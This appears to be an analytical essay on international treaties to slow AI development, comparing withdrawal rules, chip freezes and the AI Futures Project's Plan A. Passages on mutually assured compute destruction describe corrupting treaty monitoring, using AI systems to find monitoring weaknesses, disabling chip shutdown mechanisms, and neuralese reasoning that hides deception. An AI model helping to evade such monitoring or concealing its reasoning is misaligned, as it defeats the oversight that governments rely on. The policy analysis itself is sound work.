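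| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardise a country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips of a departing country | The country must hand them over or permanently disable them | No special rule |
| Consequences afterwards | Other countries may use sanctions, sabotage or force if it pursues superintelligence | Mainly damage to its reputation |

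Countries can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice, while the Washington naval treaty required two years' notice. Battleships took more than two years to build, so a country could not start and finish a new one within the notice period. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and a hundred times that limit in a month.

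### Notice periods and the response window

If a country announces its departure and keeps complying until the notice runs out, the others have time to prepare and can leave on the same day, so nobody gets a head start. In Gan's examples, restarting a programme takes at most two months, which is shorter than both notice periods. The result would be an open race, which is bad for everyone but gives no country the reward of a secret breakout.

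A long notice period is a problem for a country that has just discovered that its rival is cheating. In Gan's game, the threat of a prompt restart deters cheating. A four-month notice period would delay that restart by four months, and in the baseline example cooperation would then be possible only until about month 4. With a 12-month notice period, cooperation would not be possible even on the first day. General treaty law may let a country suspend an agreement that another has seriously breached, but a treaty that relies on this threat should state that right explicitly and waive the notice period in such cases.

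Scher and colleagues rely on a different threat. Their draft lets the victim take "Protective Actions" against the cheater, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, but its clauses on disputes, enforcement and withdrawal give the victim no right to resume development. The aim is to stop the cheater early, which makes sense if they are right that nobody could control superintelligence and a second racer would only add to the danger. This threat also avoids the problem Gan found at high levels of risk, where restarting is worse than waiting. But attacking a nuclear power's data centres would itself be dangerous, and a cheater may doubt that anyone would order it.

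The draft's formal procedures are fast but easy to block. A country has to answer a complaint within five days and open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But that decision needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Either could also veto a remote shutdown of chips, which the draft would give the Council the power to order. In a dispute between the two, each would depend on its own intelligence services and on the inspectors already stationed at declared sites. These inspectors could discover misuse of declared chips far sooner than the 31 months in Gan's example, but hidden chips would be harder to find.

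### Handing over the chips

The requirement to give up chips makes Scher and colleagues' withdrawal clause much stronger than a notice period alone. A country that gave up its chips would need years to build new data centres, and longer if it had also handed over its chip-making equipment. Other countries would have far more time to respond than the 12 months Gan allows.

But a country that leaves to race has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger arrangements that countries could set up in advance. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's clusters, chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, or countries could put their main data centres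 in third countries that could seize them.

Such measures would let countries respond almost instantly, so a shrinking window would matter much less. They would work only on chips that carry the switch or sit in the agreed place. A country could also use its switch against a rival that had done nothing wrong, for instance during a military crisis, and fear of this might keep governments from signing.

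One clause of the draft offers a less drastic way to slow the shrinking of Gan's window. It allows the Executive Council to limit yearly chip production, explicitly to prevent a stockpile that would shorten the time to superintelligence after a withdrawal. Such a limit would nearly freeze the stock, allowing only replacement of old chips and modest growth. But the Council is not required to set one, and can do so only if both members agree. In Gan's baseline, the window would already be too short by month 18.9, well before the first scheduled review after three years. The production limit would therefore protect the agreement better if it were binding from the first day.

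### A fixed term and its expiry

Finke set the notice period for withdrawal at four months because the fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build. If a country that never signed suddenly acquires enough chips to match the signatories, they should be able to leave before it finishes its data centre. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a right to withdraw at all. The notice period therefore has little to do with how much time the remaining signatories would need.

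The five-year term is harder to reconcile with the response window. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over the term. Extending Gan's model that far leaves the leader with only about a month to respond at the end of the term. Compute may well grow more slowly during a long pause, but the term is safe only if something keeps growth well below this rate. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A has the same problem.

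Everyone would also know the expiry date. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could use the final years to prepare, and that the limits might have to expand to cover those preparations. During the five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, including readiness for AI systems that escape control and for catastrophic misuse. If the signatories reject these conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a single country could end the cap by refusing, without citing any extraordinary event.

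Finke would raise the cap gradually once the signatories accept the conditions, which would limit the jump. If they fail to agree, that protection is lost, because the whole cap lapses at once after five years in which chips may have accumulated. A default schedule of small increases would be safer than letting the cap lapse, and so would keeping the existing cap in force until a new one replaces it. However, keeping the existing cap in force would give a country that wants to leave a stronger reason to do so secretly.

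## Scenario analysis: limiting software or limiting chips

A deal to slow AI can limit compute, software or both. The training caps and chip freezes described so far mainly limit compute. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China limit software and keep building chips. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. But if the deal collapses before then, whoever restarts first has far more chips than anyone had when the deal began.

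### What the plan holds back

The project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. The project's main worry is a software-driven intelligence explosion, which could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within about a year. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the project's researchers, who wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

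A review titled *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a scenario in which, from around 2030, an international body called the Consortium steers developers towards more compute and away from new methods. Companies may still study new algorithms, but they must publish them, and the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Around 2035, AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks, and its cognitive abilities then nearly stop advancing. In 2040, people hand control to AI systems that they are fairly sure are aligned with human interests.

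According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even under this slowdown US output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Why the plan lets chips grow

Chips are easier to guard than ideas because inspectors can count the machines in a data centre and watch what goes in and out, whereas a thief can copy a new training method to a file or memorise it. If most progress comes from chips, a secret project that copies every published method still lacks the hardware to use them fully.

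One member of the project estimates that a secret project could use 38% of the world's AI progress if companies publish all their research, 24% if selected auditors see it and release filtered reports, and 7% if the auditors work in isolation and tell the outside world almost nothing. These figures are personal judgments and assume that half of AI progress comes from training compute and half from algorithms and data. In the first case, algorithms and data make up nearly nine tenths of what the secret project could use.

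Spare compute also lets developers use the safer but less efficient methods mentioned earlier. For example, countries could ban "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of internal numbers instead of words that people can check for signs of deception. Developers would make up for the lost efficiency with larger models. Each company could do this without falling behind only because its rivals would have to do the same.

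Publishing all research should also weaken the incentive to race, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can copy immediately. In the scenario, chip growth funds a dividend of $45,000 for every American in 2032, which gives voters a reason to keep the deal.

### Whether compute would limit an explosion

AI systems doing research would need chips both to run and to conduct experiments. A company could run vast numbers of these systems, but they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. In that case, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would soon stall.

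*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines this argument with a standard formula from economics. Let K be the compute available for research and L the amount of thinking that researchers do, with both set to 1 today. The speed of software progress is then

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each is a poor substitute for the other, and even unlimited thinking can raise the speed only to 2^(−1/ρ) × K. With ρ = −0.4, a value researchers have used in this debate, the ceiling is about six times today's speed. Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. An explosion would be hardly noticeable at the lower ceiling, while the higher one would allow a year's worth of today's progress in under four days. Improvements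 also get harder to find, so progress would slow as it approached the ceiling.

Past discoveries don't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that help at every scale from methods that help only when developers use a lot of compute. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common today. AI researchers could find more methods like it with few chips. Barnett's catalogue likewise contained many discoveries that took little compute, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gains to methods whose benefits appear at large scale.

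The formula also implies that if ρ is negative, companies should spend a smaller share of their money on an input as it gets cheaper. Computing performance has become much cheaper, yet spending on training runs has probably grown faster than spending on researchers. Either thinking and compute replace each other more easily than the low estimates imply, or the formula leaves out some benefit of scale.

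K matters most for Plan A because the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. A hundredfold increase in chips would raise it from about 6 to about 570 times today's speed. A compute bottleneck is therefore reassuring only while the chip stock stays roughly fixed. Even if the bottleneck is tight enough to prevent an explosion in 2030, it could stop being so within a few years under a deal that lets the chip stock keep growing.

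### How much faster an explosion could become

This is the core of Tom Davidson's objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it. He estimates that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. He reports that the AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, the explosion would then be 25 times faster than in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster.

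The result depends heavily on the second input. In Gan's model of a paused company, research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so ten times as much compute makes research about 3.2 times faster. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal collapses | Growth in compute since 2030 | Duration if ten times the compute gives five times the speed | Duration under Gan's square root |
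|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

The growth figures come from one of the project's supplements, in which the chip stock grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, matching the recent trend in training compute, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson uses the middle of the second range. Using the whole range would put total growth by 2040 between 2,500-fold and 40,000-fold, and would make the explosion between 240 and 1,600 times faster. The project has kept revising its supplements, most recently on 23 September according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, so its current inputs may differ from the ones Davidson used.

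Some research takes time however many chips a company has. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if an experiment needs a week to produce results, researchers must wait a week to learn from it. Suppose such waits make up 5% of a one-year explosion, or 18 days. Speeding up everything else 25-fold, the figure for 2033, would shorten the explosion to 32 days, about twice as long as it would take without the waits. Speeding up everything else 600-fold, the figure for 2040, would shorten it to 19 days, about thirty times as long as without the waits. Davidson's claim that the explosion could take a single day therefore looks doubtful, but an explosion lasting weeks remains plausible.

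Another reader thinks today's language models learn difficult new skills too slowly to start an explosion, because developers have to retrain a model to add them. Producing ideas a hundred times faster wouldn't speed up the retraining. But this reader still considers the chips the main danger, since somebody might find a better learning method at any time and would then have enormous computing resources to run it on.

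Under the deal, unused algorithms accumulate as well as chips. A country that withdraws could start using every technique the Consortium had banned, and the instructions would already be published. Davidson doesn't estimate the size of this effect. If the banned techniques made compute ten times more productive, and this worked like a tenfold increase in chips, an explosion in 2033 would be 125 times faster instead of 25 times. A participant in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that if a simple but powerful improvement remains undiscovered because the deal discourages research, its effect when somebody finds it will be larger than if the world had restrained chips and let algorithms advance.

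The number of possible violators also grows. The project's median estimate is that a well-run secret Chinese effort could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If that share stayed constant and the world's chips increased a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, the secret effort would have half as much compute in 2033 as the whole world had in 2030. To keep hidden compute below a fixed amount, inspectors would have to account for a growing share of all chips.

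It is less clear how much danger the extra speed adds. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the risk depends more on how well people understand alignment when an explosion begins, and that this understanding should improve with each year of the deal. Developers would also have some influence over the pace and wouldn't automatically go as fast as their chips allow. That argument is convincing for a single careful developer, but much less convincing for two countries that have just resumed racing, because each would fear that the other was going at full speed.

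Davidson thinks the answer depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would cause extinction with 99% probability, making it a hundred times faster can hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the added chips could make the collapse of a deal far more dangerous than never having signed one.

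### Destroying the chips when a deal fails

The project's solution is to have the extra chips destroyed if the deal breaks down, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the violator's data centres. The owner can also blow up its own data centres as it leaves, so that the other side can't seize them.

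Both countries keep a smaller reserve in "cold storage", which preserves the balance from before the deal, with 80% of the reserve belonging to the United States, 8% to China and 12% to everyone else. If everything works, a race after the deal collapses begins with roughly the chips of 2030, and most of the hardware overhang is gone. The published algorithms remain, as does anything the party that broke the deal has copied out of its data centres, including models it could never have trained on the reserve alone.

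Detection has to be very fast. Gan's leader had months to respond to a violation, but if an explosion lasts 15 days, a third of it happens during a five-day delay. Davidson describes how a country might cheat by first corrupting the monitoring equipment, then starting the explosion in secret and continually copying out its models and discoveries. By the time its rival noticed, it would have a head start in rebuilding. It could also use millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work. That rule would be hard to write, because researchers who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

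Even after a country detects cheating, it could take too long to destroy the cheater's data centres. The cheater might disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips beforehand, disrupt the rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson would therefore bar each country from having any military presence near its own data centres. If a third power such as Europe put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither the United States nor China could stop a European intelligence explosion on its own, and the United States could not stop one that China and Europe started together.

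Davidson worries most that governments would not go through with destroying a rival's chips. Fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking under nuclear deterrence, but it would undermine this plan, because a country that destroys its rival's chips expects to lose its own. If the United States cheated, China could either race with both countries' chips intact or start an exchange in which both lose them. In an exchange, China would also lose its gains in relative strength. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in cold storage.

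Each side would have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because a country with its factories and billions of robots intact could soon rebuild. The plan confines the factories and robots to special economic zones that the other country can easily strike. In practice, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and he expects vastly stronger pressure against this plan.

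The encrypted messages could make the decision easier if officials had to approve each one, because hesitating would then stop the rival's chips, whereas bombing them requires a government to act. But officials would probably automate the messages to avoid accidental shutdowns, and then someone would again have to decide to stop the messages. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies, and the governments would have to trust AI with the decision before they had finished learning how to make it trustworthy.

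Like the attacks in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, this threat can be credible even from a government that considers a race suicidal. But Plan A's safeguard depends on both governments staying convinced for a decade, through several elections and changes of leadership, that a fast explosion would be catastrophic. It also depends on building the data centres where they are vulnerable. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres in Canada, though thezvi doesn't consider this an especially hard part of the problem.

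### Freezing chips and letting software advance

Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, at least at the start. Countries would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Developers would use permitted improvements as they found them, so less latent capability would build up. Breaking this deal would also take longer than breaking Plan A, which only requires a country to run different software on chips it already owns. Here, the country would have to build data centres, and perhaps factories, before it could scale up, which takes between one and five years on the lead times given earlier.

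Davidson's main argument is that mistakes with a chip freeze are easier to reverse. If researchers found after a few years that they couldn't trust models that think in neuralese, countries could lift the freeze and build more chips, though this would be slow. If countries found under Plan A that nobody could detect cheating in time, they would have to dismantle hugely valuable data centres and factories, despite strong political resistance. So when nobody knows which approach is safer, Davidson would start with the chip freeze.

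Under a chip freeze, developers would lose the safety benefits of abundant compute. They would start with less capable AI and would have to get more out of each chip, possibly by using neuralese early. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe, unless they want to enforce a ban on them forever. Plan A would give them stronger AI systems with readable reasoning to help with this problem, while a chip freeze would leave them with weaker AI help but more freedom to stop if the work went badly.

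Leaks are the other serious drawback. When software drives progress, a thief who steals the latest methods gets most of what the legitimate developers have gained. Davidson suggests tightening security, preferring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software and chips together so that the best programs run badly on other hardware. A hidden cluster would also matter more if the world had stopped building chips. A secret stock of 100,000 chips as powerful as an H100 might then give its owner a real advantage. If the United States had five billion such chips, the limit that Plan A sets for 2032, the same stock would be 0.002% of the American total.

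Some critics fear a discovery that would make any chip limit ineffective. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant expects researchers to find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This participant would make spreading advanced AI knowledge a serious crime, and would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asks how a deal could survive if both governments knew the algorithm, since each could run it in secret. Keeping the algorithm between the two governments would not prevent this, and publishing it would give it to everyone else too.

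Governments would also have trouble deciding which software progress to allow. A commenter on Forethought's site asks how the US and China would decide whether a piece of research is acceptable. Both plans have this problem, because the Consortium also has to judge algorithms. It is more serious when software is the only source of progress and every decision about research also sets the pace.

A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario for months, favours a variant called "Plan A*". It tightly restricts the supply of compute and relies on the chip shortage to slow algorithmic research. The contributor thinks this alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. If dangerous AI initially needed a hundred times more compute than anyone was allowed, methods could improve by no more than 36% a year for a 15-year delay, or 17% a year for a 30-year delay.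 Both rates are below every estimate of recent progress given earlier, and far below most of them. To achieve these delays, the variant needs either a starting margin much larger than a hundredfold or a shortage severe enough to stop most experiments.

China might also be reluctant to sign. In the project's figures for cold storage, the United States has ten times as much compute as China before the deal, and a freeze would make that ratio permanent. Plan A brings China much closer to parity and gives it the leading algorithms, which makes the deal more attractive to Beijing. But Davidson counts these gains against the plan, because they would leave China in a far stronger position if the deal collapsed and a race began.

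### What the project's own odds imply

The project member who estimated the leaks also estimated how likely the main alternatives are to lead to a great future. They gave a 95% chance to a ten-year Plan A that governments carry out well, 50% to a uniform ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% to no slowdown at all. These estimates are one person's beliefs and don't come from a model or data set.

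The 95% applies only if the deal works as the scenario describes. A colleague on the project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or weakening significantly within its first ten years. If the yearly risk is constant at 6.7%, about three fifths of the ten-year risk falls after the third year, when the chip stock is already more than a hundred times larger. The same colleague separately estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the work done under the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to respond.

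A rough calculation shows how much Davidson's objection could change the ranking. Suppose the deal has an even chance of holding, and that a collapse leaves the world with the same 20% chance of a good outcome as if nobody had slowed down. Plan A then has a 57.5% chance of a good outcome overall. If the accumulated chips reduce the chance of a good outcome after a collapse to zero, Plan A still has a 47.5% chance. Harsh compute caps would have a 35% chance if they carried the same risk of collapse and a collapse led to an ordinary race. On these numbers, the accumulated chips make Plan A considerably worse, but it is still better than harsh caps or no slowdown.

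The comparison changes for the kind of chip freeze Davidson has in mind, which would leave room for safety research and careful software progress. In the worst case for Plan A, such a freeze would be the better option if it offered more than a 75% chance of a good outcome while it lasted. If Plan A's collapse were no worse than an ordinary race, the freeze would need to offer more than 95%. Nobody at the project has published an estimate for this kind of freeze. The required chance would fall if a freeze were less likely to break down than Plan A, and it could rise if voters without a growing dividend turned against the deal sooner.
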